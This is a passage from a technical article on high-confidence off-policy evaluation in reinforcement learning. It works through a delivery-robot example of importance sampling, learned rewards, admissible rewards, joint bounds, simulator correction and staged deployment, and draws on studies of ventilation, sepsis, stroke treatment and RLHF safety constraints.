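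0.3 × 3² + 0.7 × (1/7)² = 2.714.

The demonstrator chooses independently on each stretch, so we multiply by 2.714 for every further decision.

| Decisions per episode | Mean squared weight | Effective episodes out of 1,000 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.714 | 368 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| 5 | 147 | 7 | 243 |
| 10 | 21,700 | 0.05 | 59,049 |

If an episode had three stretches, the log would be about as informative as 50 episodes of policy A. With ten stretches, it is less informative than one such episode, and matching 50 would take more than a million logged episodes. Per-decision weights help with the rewards from the first few stretches, but the weight on the tenth stretch's reward still has a mean square of 21,700.

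The effective sample size formula can hide the problem when applied to an actual log, because its result can never be below 1. About 87% of logs of this size contain no episode with nine or more fast stretches, although such episodes make up three-quarters of policy A's behaviour. In those logs, the effective sample size is typically 2 or 3. If the log also has no episode with eight fast stretches, the figure rises to about 13, so the estimate looks more reliable even though the data are less relevant. The sum of the weights is therefore a useful second check. It should be close to 1,000, but it averages only about 264 in logs with no episode of nine or more fast stretches.

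Suppose an episode can have at most 20 deliveries and 10 near-collisions, so its total reward lies between −20 and 20. Rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, policy A's true value of 6 becomes 0.65. With a typical log and the best cap, the 95% lower bound is about 0.001 on this scale, which is almost −20 on the original scale. The bound is valid, but it gives the operator almost no information about policy A, because no policy can have a value below −20.

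Random exploration would have produced a better log, but still not a good one. If the robot had driven fast on a random half of its stretches, the mean squared weight would be 1.64 per decision and 141 per episode, giving an effective sample size of seven episodes.

### What tighter intervals assume

Other methods get more from the same log by adding assumptions about the environment.

A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction of the policy's value and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, where q̂ is the model's prediction of the reward, the estimate is the average of

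q̂(s, π(s)) + w·(r − q̂(s, a)).

When the model is good, r − q̂ is small, so large weights distort the estimate less. The estimate is still unbiased with a poor model, provided the weights are correct. Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* reports that its extension of this idea often reduces the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. But the correction requires logged actions that match the new policy's choices. When there are none, as *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* points out, the estimate comes entirely from the model.

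The model-based bootstrap does not use importance weights. Hanna and colleagues resample the logged episodes to create many new datasets, fit a model of the environment to each, and run the evaluation policy in every model. The fifth percentile of the resulting values is an approximate 95% lower bound. They call such bounds "semi-safe" because resampling has no guarantee for a finite log. Resampling also can't reveal an error that all the fitted models share. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on this error, but it contains the importance weights that the method was meant to avoid, and they find it too loose to subtract from the lower bound in practice.

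Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, work with action values. The evaluation policy's true action values must satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)].

For each candidate Q, their method measures how badly the logged transitions violate this equation. It keeps every candidate whose violation could be due to sampling error, and reports the lowest and highest policy values among them. This gives a proven interval without requiring the behaviour policy's probabilities or multiplying weights over long episodes. But the user has to choose a class of functions that contains the true Q. If the class doesn't contain it, the interval may miss the true policy value.

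The robot example shows how much depends on such assumptions. Chaining single logged steps, as described earlier, estimates policy A's near-collisions with a standard error of 0.18. If c = 2 and the delivery count is exact, the approximate lower bound is 5.4.

| Method | Assumption about near-collisions | Lower bound for policy A (true value 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capped importance sampling | None | −20 |
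| Chained steps | They depend only on the current speed and the previous one | 5.4 |
| Chained steps | They depend only on the current speed | 9.7 |

All three bounds come from the same 1,000 episodes and the same correct reward. The second is useful and correct, but the third is far too high because its assumption is false. In this example, someone could discover the mistake by checking whether near-collisions in the log depend on the previous speed, but only because the log includes that speed.

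### Two sources of error in an estimated value

With a linear reward, an estimated value is V̂ = ŵ·μ̂, where ŵ now stands for the learned reward weights and μ̂ for the estimated feature expectations. The true value is V = w·μ. Adding and subtracting ŵ·μ gives

V̂ − V = (ŵ − w)·μ + ŵ·(μ̂ − μ).

The first term is the reward error, which depends on the states the new policy actually visits. The second is the visit error, which comes from misjudging what the policy will do in its environment. The same split works for a neural-network reward. The reward error is then the expected total, under the new policy, of the learned reward minus the true reward, and the visit error is the error in estimating the expected total of the learned reward.

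Suppose the true c is 2, and the modeller left out the previous speed, so the estimate of policy A's feature expectations is (14, 2) instead of (14, 4).

| Learned c | Estimated value | Reward error | Visit error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | −8 | 8 | 0 |

Correcting the penalty from 1.5 to 2 removes the reward error but increases the visit error, because each missing near-collision now carries a larger penalty. The total error falls only from 5 to 4. With c = 4, the two errors happen to cancel and the estimate is exactly right, so one accurate prediction does not show that either the reward or the visit estimate is correct.

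Demonstrations and comparisons can reduce the reward error, but only for behaviour they cover. The earlier network that ignored every near-collision after the second was wrong by 0.2 under the demonstrator's policy but by 4.2 under policy A. Evidence about what people want also cannot show how often policy A will nearly hit something, so even someone who knew the true reward would need data on that.

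Importance sampling with a learned reward does not solve this problem, because the resulting bound applies to the policy's value under the learned reward. If the learned c is 1.5, policy A is worth 8 under that reward, so a lower bound of 7 would be valid for the learned reward but too high for the true one. Using the same reward in training and evaluation makes the mistake harder to notice. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, the model-based estimate of a treatment policy's value uses the reward function on which the policy was trained, so an error in that function would affect both the policy and the estimate.

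### The bounds from Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX produces lower bounds from demonstrations and preferences without observing any true rewards, so one might object that it already gives high-confidence evaluation from logged data. Brown and Niekum describe their problem as significantly harder than standard high-confidence off-policy evaluation, where the log contains true rewards and the behaviour policy's probabilities are usually available.

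It is harder in those respects but easier in another, because the feature expectations came from rollouts in the game. Simulating the game nearly eliminates the visit error, and the bound accounts for uncertainty about the reward.

Without a simulator, the obvious substitute is to multiply the sampled rewards by feature expectations estimated from the log. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4/3 and 4, and that the estimate for policy A is (14, 2). Policy A's 5% lower bound is then 14 − 2 × 3.87 = 6.3, which is higher than the demonstrator's 6.1. A lower bound on the gain over the demonstrator, which is the safer test, also favors policy A, at 0.1. With the correct feature expectations, the two bounds for policy A are −1.5 and −7.6. Drawing more samples from the posterior would not reveal the mistake, because every sampled reward is multiplied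 by the same wrong estimate.

Bayesian REX also does not determine the scale of the reward, so an operator who needs a guarantee in deliveries or dollars has to set the scale another way.

### Four more requirements

The log has to contain the true rewards. Clicks can be recorded directly, but logs of driving or medical treatment usually contain only states, actions and some measured outcomes. An outcome can be a poor substitute for the reward. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found this when evaluating policies for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots, using data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on admission.

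When the reward included an extra penalty for early deterioration, a learned policy appeared better than the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted the part of the reward that could be predicted from the patient's condition before treatment, and the advantage fell to 0.0025, which was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). A standard sensitivity analysis had suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain the original result, but that analysis does not test the reward itself. The study doesn't prove that the policy is useless, and Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit. The p-values are also uncertain because they come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients.

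The weights also require the behaviour policy's probabilities. Feng and colleagues observe that these are often unavailable, and that a single behaviour policy may not exist if several people produced the data. The usual remedy is to estimate the probabilities by behavioural cloning, but small errors multiply over an episode. If the demonstrator's chance of driving fast is 30% and the estimate is 30.5%, the weight of an episode with nine fast stretches is about 14% too low. *PERRY* (2025), which constructs intervals using additional data, assumes in its theory that the behaviour policy is known, though it also applies its methods where the policy has to be estimated. This problem is manageable when the other problems are absent. Brown and Niekum cite work from 2019 that obtained high-confidence bounds with an unknown behaviour policy, but with access to the true rewards.

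Hidden factors are a more serious problem because more data of the same kind does not help. Suppose the demonstrator drives fast only on empty streets, which make up 30% of all stretches, and the log does not record how busy the streets are. Fast driving never causes a near-collision on an empty street but does so half the time on a busy one. In the log, the demonstrator seems to drive fast on a random 30% of stretches, and fast driving appears perfectly safe. Policy A's speed does not depend on traffic, so it would have about three near-collisions per episode (10 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5).

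Importance sampling, doubly robust estimates and fitted models would all miss unrecorded factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions. It also warns that modelling a problem as a Markov decision process does not rule out such factors.

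Finally, the data used to compute the bound must not have influenced the reward or the policy. Suppose someone trains 20 equally good policies, computes a 95% lower bound for each, and deploys the one with the highest bound. Each bound has a 5% chance of exceeding the policy's true value. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too high is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and picking the highest bound tends to pick one that is too high. Training a policy on the log searches through far more than 20 candidates. When the reward is also learned from the same episodes, it may fit chance patterns in them, and training then fits the policy to those patterns too.

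According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all work on confidence intervals assumes that the evaluation policy was fixed in advance. But *SNPL* (2025) computes bounds that hold jointly for all the policies a procedure might select, provided the selection is not too sensitive to the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) gives an algorithm whose guarantee covers the policy it chooses from the log. Neither guarantee corrects errors in a learned reward.

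### How current estimators perform

Long episodes make evaluation from logged data difficult even in a very small problem with a known reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven estimators on a simulated programme of home visits to families, with five states, two actions and episodes of 4 to 64 periods. The old and new policies are most alike for the families with the least need, where the mean squared importance weight is about 1.06 per decision. Even at that rate, it would compound to about 48 over 64 decisions, so 500 logged trajectories would carry about as much information as ten trajectories from the new policy, at most.

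Standard robotics benchmarks use much longer episodes. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates ten policies on each of several logs of simulated walking robots, with 768 steps per trajectory. Suppose a new policy is so close to the old one that the mean squared weight is only 1.01 per step. Over 768 steps, the mean squared weight still grows to about 2,100, so 1,000 logged trajectories would have an effective sample size of about half a trajectory. This is why work on long episodes relies heavily on models and action values.

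Choosing among those models is difficult because held-out data don't directly show which one is most accurate. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why it doesn't work to pick the model with the smallest squared difference between each predicted action value and the next reward plus the next predicted value. This difference includes random variation in what happens next, and a wrong model can make that variation look smaller.

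For example, suppose a gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and the reward comes one step later. The correct values are 5 before the gamble and 10 or 0 after it. Their squared error is 25 on the first step and zero on the second. A model that predicts 5 before the gamble and 7.5 or 2.5 after it has a squared error of 6.25 on each step, so its total error is lower even though its values after the gamble are wrong.

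Van der Laan and colleagues propose a better test, which compares the candidates in pairs. On benchmarks, the version without importance weights was about as accurate as an earlier pairwise method, and often more accurate on a simulated one-legged hopper. But its guarantees are relative to the best available candidate, and all the candidates may be poor.

Benchmarks also provide little evidence about confidence bounds. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) lists the usual measures as the average error, the correlation between estimated and true rankings, and the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. None of these tests whether a 95% bound is correct 95% of the time. Researchers can measure an estimator's error on benchmarks only because they can run each policy in a simulator to find its true value.

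Medical studies have no such check. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) limits how far the evaluation policies can depart from recorded practice, caps the importance ratios, repeats the analysis without the cap, and trains its evaluation models separately from the model that selected the treatments. These precautions can make an estimate more stable, but they can't show how close it is to the policy's true value.

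Even short episodes do not guarantee good coverage. Rhee's stroke patients had only two decisions each, but some treatments were 35 times as common as others, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the data. Rhee also estimated value without weights in two ways, using either the action values from training or new ones fitted for the finished policy. Across about 450 training runs, the first method gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as the second. A training algorithm's own estimate of its policy's value is therefore not evidence that the policy is good.

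Some policies are much easier to evaluate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasizes that the data need to cover only the states and actions of the policy under evaluation, not those of every possible policy, and that valid intervals exist under fairly mild conditions. If the robot drove fast on 40% of its stretches instead of 30%, the mean squared weight over ten decisions would be about 1.6, and the 1,000 logged episodes would have an effective sample size of 628. But such a small change also offers less improvement. At c = 1, this policy has a value of 9.3, compared with 9 for the demonstrator's and 10 for policy A.

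## Ways to get a trustworthy estimate from logged data

The policy that drives fast on 40% of stretches is easy to evaluate from the demonstrator's log because it stays close to the logged behaviour. Its episode weights cannot exceed (4/3)^10 = 17.8, compared with 59,049 for policy A. It makes about 10.7 deliveries with 1.33 near-collisions, and it is better than policy A, policy B and the demonstrator's policy when c is between about 1.25 and 2.

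Someone who can adjust the reward could therefore look for one that leads to a policy like this.

### Admissible rewards

Prasad and colleagues ask which rewards lead to policies that can be evaluated from a given log. They assume a linear reward whose weights sum to 1 in absolute value, and call a reward admissible if it meets two conditions.

The first is consistency. Let μ_b be the feature expectations of the people who produced the log, and μ those of the best policy under weights w. Then

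1/Δ_c ≤ (w·μ_b)/(w·μ) ≤ Δ_c,

where the user chooses Δ_c ≥ 1. The best policy's value must be within this factor of past practice. If training always found the best policy and the estimates were exact, the ratio could never exceed 1, so the upper limit only catches errors in training or estimation.

The second is evaluability. It requires

w·μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δ_e)·w·μ,

where μ_lb uses the lower confidence limit of every feature with a positive weight and the upper limit of every feature with a negative weight. For the robot, this means the fewest plausible deliveries and the most plausible near-collisions. Adding up a separate margin for each feature can only lower the bound, so this step is safe.

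The acceptance test for a proposed set of weights is as follows.

1. Train the best policy for these weights on the log.
2. Average the logged episodes to get μ_b, and estimate μ by per-decision importance sampling.
3. Compute μ_lb from the spread of the weighted feature totals.
4. Check both conditions. If one fails, reject the weights and keep the violated inequality to guide the search for better ones.

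In the robot example, the test gives these results for four proposed penalties.

| Proposed c | Best of the four policies | Demonstrator's value divided by the best value | Effective episodes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy A | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 40% policy | 0.98 | 628 |
| 3 | Demonstrator | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Policy B | 0.91 | 28 |

With Δ_c = 1.2, all four penalties are consistent. Policy A passes at c = 1 even though it drives fast three times as often as the demonstrator, because the condition compares values rather than behaviour. Only the evaluability condition can reject Policy A.

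The consistency ratio also makes sense only when values are positive, so Prasad and colleagues add a constant to the reward where necessary. Adding the constant changes what the threshold means. If every value in the example were higher by 100, the ratio at c = 1 would be 109/110, or 0.99.

Passing the test does not prove a 95% lower bound on the policy's value. The full empirical Bernstein bound also subtracts a term proportional to the largest possible weighted return, which Prasad and colleagues absorb into the threshold Δ_e. For 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the missing term is 15% of the largest possible return for the 40% policy and over 500 times that return for policy A. Anyone who needs a guarantee should compute the complete bound for the final policy on episodes that were not used to choose it.

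### Finding the nearest admissible reward

If the designer's proposed weights fail, a second algorithm searches for the passing weights closest to them. In each round it trains a policy on a randomly perturbed sum of the weights found so far, estimates that policy's features, and solves for the weights nearest to the proposed ones that satisfy the resulting constraints. It returns the average of the weights from all rounds and a policy that randomly mixes the trained policies. With approximate training, the admissible set may not be convex, so the average can fall outside it. Rerunning the acceptance test on the final weights would check for this.

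For the robot, a designer who proposes c = 1 would get a penalty just above 1.25, the point at which the 40% policy overtakes policy A. If c really is 1, the 40% policy gives the operator about a third of the improvement that policy A would bring, but the operator can evaluate it from the log.

The new penalty reflects what the log contains rather than a change in anyone's preferences, so the operator should also bound the final policy's value under the original reward. This needs no new data, because the same feature estimates work with any reward weights.

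In a simulated HIV treatment task, Prasad and colleagues started with equal weights on viral load, white blood cells and drug use. After 20 rounds, the weights on viral load and white blood cells were −0.11 and 0.57, close to the true values of −0.1 and 0.5. But the policy that produced the log had been trained on the true reward, so moving the weights towards the logged behaviour also brought them closer to the true values. This may not happen with real logs, because clinicians may have been pursuing something else.

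Anyone implementing the method should use the 2020 formulas. An earlier version, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2019), prints the evaluability inequality backwards and uses the probability ratio of a single step, whereas the 2020 version multiplies the ratios of all steps so far.

### The ventilator study

The main application is deciding when to take intensive-care patients off mechanical ventilation. Prasad and colleagues used 6,883 admissions, 3,000 for training and 3,883 for testing. The reward had three penalties, for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to put the patient back on it (reintubation), and for abnormal vital signs while off it. (The printed formula for the first penalty has a minimum where the description requires a maximum.)

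They tried four starting rewards and measured the effective sample size of the test data before and after the search.

| Starting reward penalizes | Effective sample size before | Effective sample size after | Final weights (duration, reintubation, vital signs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 8 | 14 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Reintubation only | 304 | 352 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 32 | 37 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 |
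| All three equally | 16 | 33 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 |

The search increased the effective sample size every time, but three of the four results are still very small. The 95% margin of error for a yes-or-no outcome is about ±26 percentage points with 14 effective patients and about ±5 with 352. The choice of starting reward mattered far more than the search did. These effective sample sizes come from trajectories cut to about 20 steps, and they would probably be lower for complete admissions. The study uses effective sample size as a proxy for variance and reports no lower bounds on the value of these policies.

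Staying close to past practice also preserves its faults. The admissible weights clustered where the duration penalty had a large negative weight, which rewards keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians are known to keep patients on it too long. The third search ended with a negative weight on the reintubation penalty, so this reward, taken literally, favours taking patients off too early. A clinician needs to inspect the final weights, even when the effective sample size is large.

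The data also include only patients who were successfully discharged, so they can't show how a policy would affect the risk of death.

### A joint bound on reward and behaviour

Restricting the reward reduces the visit error but does not address uncertainty about the reward. A joint bound accounts for both by taking the worst combination from a set of plausible rewards and a set of plausible feature expectations.

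1. Set aside some logged episodes. Use the rest, together with the comparisons, to fit the reward and train the policy π.
2. From the comparisons, construct a set 𝒲 that contains the true weights w with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
3. From the episodes set aside, construct a set 𝒰 that contains μ(π) with probability at least 1 − δ₂.
4. Compute L = min w′·m over all w′ in 𝒲 and m in 𝒰.

If both sets contain the truth, then V(π) = w·μ(π) is one of the values in the minimum, so it can't be below L. The chance that at least one set misses the truth is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Therefore

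P(V(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ₁ − δ₂.

This argument holds even if the two errors are dependent. The episodes must be set aside because 𝒰 is valid only for a policy chosen without using them. The comparisons can be reused because 𝒲 only has to contain the true weights, which do not depend on the policy being evaluated.

When 𝒰 consists of a separate interval for each feature, the minimum over m follows the same sign rule as μ_lb. With k features, δ₂ has to be divided among the k limits. For the robot, the result is

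L = (lowest plausible deliveries) − (highest plausible c) × (highest plausible near-collisions).

Suppose the comparisons put c between 1.5 and 2.5 with 97.5% confidence, and we have set aside 1,000 episodes. The delivery counts are exact, and the remaining 2.5% error allowance is used for the upper limit on near-collisions. The table uses chained steps for policy A, with the previous speed recorded, and approximate normal limits throughout.

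| Policy | Estimated near-collisions | Upper limit | Bound with only c uncertain | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1 | 1.06 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 40% policy | 1.33 | 1.42 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Policy A | 4 | 4.35 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The same method can bound the gain over current practice, using the same c for both policies. The 40% policy scores about 0.2 higher than the demonstrator's policy at c = 1.5 and about 0.2 lower at c = 2.5, even before allowing for sampling error, so the operator does not yet have good reason to switch. The operator should collect more comparisons first, because the operator could not tell from even an unlimited log whether c is below 2.

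The joint bound is reliable only if both of its sets are. If the log omits the previous speed, policy A's joint bound rises above 8, although the policy's true value at c = 2 is 6. If 𝒲 comes from a Bayesian posterior, the final probability holds only on average over the prior. The bound also tends to be cautious, because the worst reward and the worst feature expectations rarely occur together.

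A neural-network reward has no short vector μ to estimate, but one can list a finite number of plausible reward networks, use the episodes set aside to compute a lower confidence limit on the policy's total reward under each, and report the lowest limit. With M networks, each limit is allowed a failure probability of δ₂/M. The guarantee then also requires that one of the networks be correct, or close enough that its error can be subtracted.

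### A final test that can refuse

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same discipline of held-out data to language models. They fit a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a cost model C to judgements of harm. Training maximizes the reward while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a threshold τ. The candidate model then answers held-out prompts, and the program computes an upper limit on its average cost,

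C̄ + t·s/√m,

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m costs and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. If the limit is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the user can keep the old model. (As printed, the test compares the limit with zero, so anyone who sets τ below zero has to subtract it first.)

This approach comes from the Seldonian framework, which requires an algorithm to satisfy stated constraints with a chosen probability. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes earlier high-confidence methods for digital marketing as a special case of the framework in which the only constraint is that expected return must increase.

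In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the method never returned a model that violated the constraint. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. In a separate comparison with one run per threshold, an earlier method without the final test violated the two strictest of five thresholds, while the new method satisfied all five.

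The guarantee applies only to the learned cost and does not extend to human judgement. Comparisons do not determine the cost model's zero point, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the fit unchanged but could turn a pass into a fail. The earlier method added loss terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out. A threshold of zero therefore needs a separate check against responses people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

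The test assumes that average costs are normally distributed and that future prompts resemble the held-out ones. It also requires fresh answers from the new model. These are easy to get in text generation, but a hospital log does not contain them, so the final test there would need one of the off-policy bounds.

### Evaluation from preferences

*Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where both the reward and the policy's behaviour must be estimated from fixed data. Its algorithm fits a reward network to people's choices between state–action pairs. It then works backwards from the last step, fitting action values to the learned reward plus the estimated value of the next logged state.

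Leaving out logarithms and a term that shrinks faster, the average error is at most proportional to

H·κ₁·K^(−α/(2α+d)) + H·(κ₁ + κ₂)·K_p^(−α̃/(2α̃+2d̃)).

K is the number of logged transitions for each step of the episode, and K_p is the number of preferences. The dimension d is the number of independent quantities that determine the state–action pair, and d̃ is the number that determine the reward. α and α̃ measure the smoothness of the corresponding functions. With α = 2 and d = 4, halving the first term takes 16 times as many transitions. If the reward is simpler, with α̃ = 4 and d̃ = 2, halving the second term takes eight times as many preferences.

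κ₁ measures how well the log covers the evaluation policy, and κ₂ does the same for the preference data. Each adds up a mismatch over the steps of the episode, with a mismatch of 1 for perfect coverage. For policy A, if the state records the previous speed, κ₁ is at most about 26, compared with 10 for perfect coverage. The corresponding figure for whole-episode importance weights, the square root of 21,700, is 147. Coverage is much less of a problem when the method only has to match single steps.

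The two kinds of mismatch add rather than multiply. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation from preferences can be as efficient as evaluation with observed rewards, provided that the reward is simple enough and there are enough preferences. This is encouraging, but the conditions are demanding.

- The networks must be able to represent the action values that each backward step produces.
- People must judge single steps by their immediate reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. Someone who thinks ahead, as in the regret model, violates this.
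- There must be a reference state–action pair with a reward of zero that people can also choose. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave open.

The theorem also bounds the average error up to unknown constants. It shows which data to collect, but nobody can use it to calculate a 95% lower bound.

### Evaluation from ratings

If the people affected rated every logged episode, the log would contain the true return, at least as those people see it, and there would be no error from a learned reward. Suppose people rate the robot's episodes from 0 to 10, and the 40% policy would average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 rated episodes, capped importance sampling would typically give a 95% lower bound of about 6.1. For policy A, the bound would still be close to zero, because ratings don't improve coverage.

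One rating for a long episode is hard to use because its weight is the product of the ratios from every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides each rating into rewards for single steps. A network outputs step rewards that add up to the rating, with a penalty for giving similar situations different rewards. Any standard estimator can then use these rewards.

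They tested this on deep brain stimulation for four people with Parkinson's disease. The score for each session combined the patient's satisfaction (half the total), hand speed and tremor. For each patient, they measured the true average score of six policies in clinical tests lasting more than 100 minutes. With all four estimators, the new method had lower errors and ranked policies better than the simpler alternatives.

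The study also suggests that the programmed reward is a poor substitute for a rating. For each patient, the correlation between the two across six policies was between −0.28 and −0.60. Gao and colleagues say the correlations are negative because the programmed reward consists only of penalties, but that alone can't make a correlation negative. Unless they recorded penalties as positive amounts, policies that did better on the programmed reward tended to get worse ratings.

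A second study, of a tutoring system with 1,288 students, used logs from 1,148 of them to predict how much students would improve between two exams under four later policies. The mean error of importance sampling fell from 0.77, when the whole result counted as the last step's reward, to 0.57, and the rank correlation rose from 0.4 to 0.8. But the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate did not fall (0.36 before and 0.41 after, with wide error ranges). The true values are also uncertain, because only 140 students used the four policies.

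These are point estimates without confidence bounds. A learned model divides the ratings into step rewards, so a bound computed from those rewards would not account for the model's mistakes. The original ratings are safer when a guarantee matters more than precision.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Even a few real trials make an approximate simulator much more useful. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) presents methods meant to make simulated tests resemble real ones, such as matching physical parameters and placing real backgrounds behind simulated objects. These methods reduce the simulator's error but do not bound the error that remains.

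Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the remaining error. Their method, SureSim, draws test situations at random, simulates the policy in all of them and runs it for real in a random subset of n. If Y is the real score and f the simulated one, the estimate is

average of (Y − f) over the n paired trials + average of f over all the simulations.

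The expected values of f cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. A poor simulator only makes the interval wider. SureSim needs scores within known limits to give an interval that is valid for small samples.

Simulation saves real trials only if Y − f varies less than Y. Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations and ρ the correlation between paired scores. The variance of the difference is σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f, which is smaller than σ_Y² when

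ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y).

If the two scores vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5.

The experiments fit this condition. With 60 paired trials of a robot arm picking up objects, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation was 0.72 and by over 20% when it was 0.59. It did not help when the correlation was about −0.05. These reductions are modest. The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection from the real ones, while the guarantee assumes that both come from the same population.

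For the robot with c = 2, the straight-line simulator gives policy A a value of 10, but its true value is 6. Suppose that across 60 paired trials, the real and simulated values have a correlation of 0.7 and each have a standard deviation of 4. The correction averages −4, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.4, the same as from 100 real trials alone. But 60 real trials of policy A would cause about 240 near-collisions, so this remedy suits policies that are already likely to be safe.

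The correction can also remove error in the learned reward. If people score the real trials and the learned reward scores the simulated ones, Y − f contains both the reward error and the visit error. If the learned reward scores both, the correction removes only the visit error. The simulation saves many real trials only if the people's scores and the learned reward share a scale, but the estimate is unbiased even if they don't.

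SureSim also has a two-stage version, which computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds them. Like the joint bound, it divides the permitted error between the two. Badithela and colleagues give about 90% of the permitted error to the correction, because real trials are scarce and extra simulations are easy to run.

They suggest video models that predict the result of a robot's actions as another source of simulated scores. These models can predict events that would not happen, but the paired correction would still apply. It would also apply to a dynamics model fitted to a log, as long as the real trials were not used to fit it.

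### Expert review of influential records

When no real trials are possible, experts can at least check the records that most affect an estimate. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) define a record's influence as the change in the estimated value when that record is removed, divided by the estimate. They derive formulas for computing influence without refitting the model for every record.

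The result determines what to do next.

- If no record has much influence, the estimate passes this check, though it could still be wrong for other reasons.
- If a few records do, a domain expert judges whether what happened in them is typical. If an expert rejects one, the analyst can declare the estimate unreliable, recompute it without the record, or limit the claim to starting states that don't depend on it.
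- If an influential record leads to a state where the log has no example of the new policy's action in similar circumstances, the log can't evaluate the policy. No expert is needed to establish this.

Importance sampling weights whole episodes. In a log of 1,000 episodes, one with nine fast stretches adds 2.8 times its return to the estimate for policy A, so a single episode can dominate the result. For the 40% policy, no episode can add more than 1.8% of its return.

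Gottesman and colleagues present this as a way to find problems, not as a guarantee. Removing records after seeing their influence invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because the remaining data are no longer a random sample. An expert reviewing the data can recognise untypical records but has no way to examine missing ones.

### Deploying in stages

A log that can't be used to evaluate a policy very different from the one that collected it can often be used to evaluate a similar one. Running that similar policy then produces a log for evaluating the next. The robot could go from driving fast on 30% of stretches to 40%, then 50%, and so on up to policy A's 90%. If each stage collects 1,000 episodes, its log provides at least 545 effective episodes for evaluating the next stage. Evaluating policy A directly from the 1,000 episodes collected at 30% would provide only 0.05 effective episodes.

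The operator may also find that policy A isn't worth reaching. With c = 2, the value is 8.0 at 40%, 7.9 at 50% and 7.6 at 60%, so the estimates would start to fall long before the robot drove fast on nearly every stretch.

Deploying in stages also solves two problems with the original log. The robot can record the exact probability of each action. Because its choices depend only on the recorded state and chance, unrecorded traffic can no longer influence both its speed and its near-collisions. The first stage still depends on the demonstrator's log, so it should be small. With six stages, each with a 95% confidence bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 30%, so each stage should use a sixth of the total permitted chance of error.

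As extra protection in the Parkinson's study, clinicians screened every policy before testing, and specialists set a safe range for stimulation strength that no policy could leave. A bound on the average value does not rule out a rare disaster, so limits like these have to be in place before the first trial when a single bad episode would be unacceptable.
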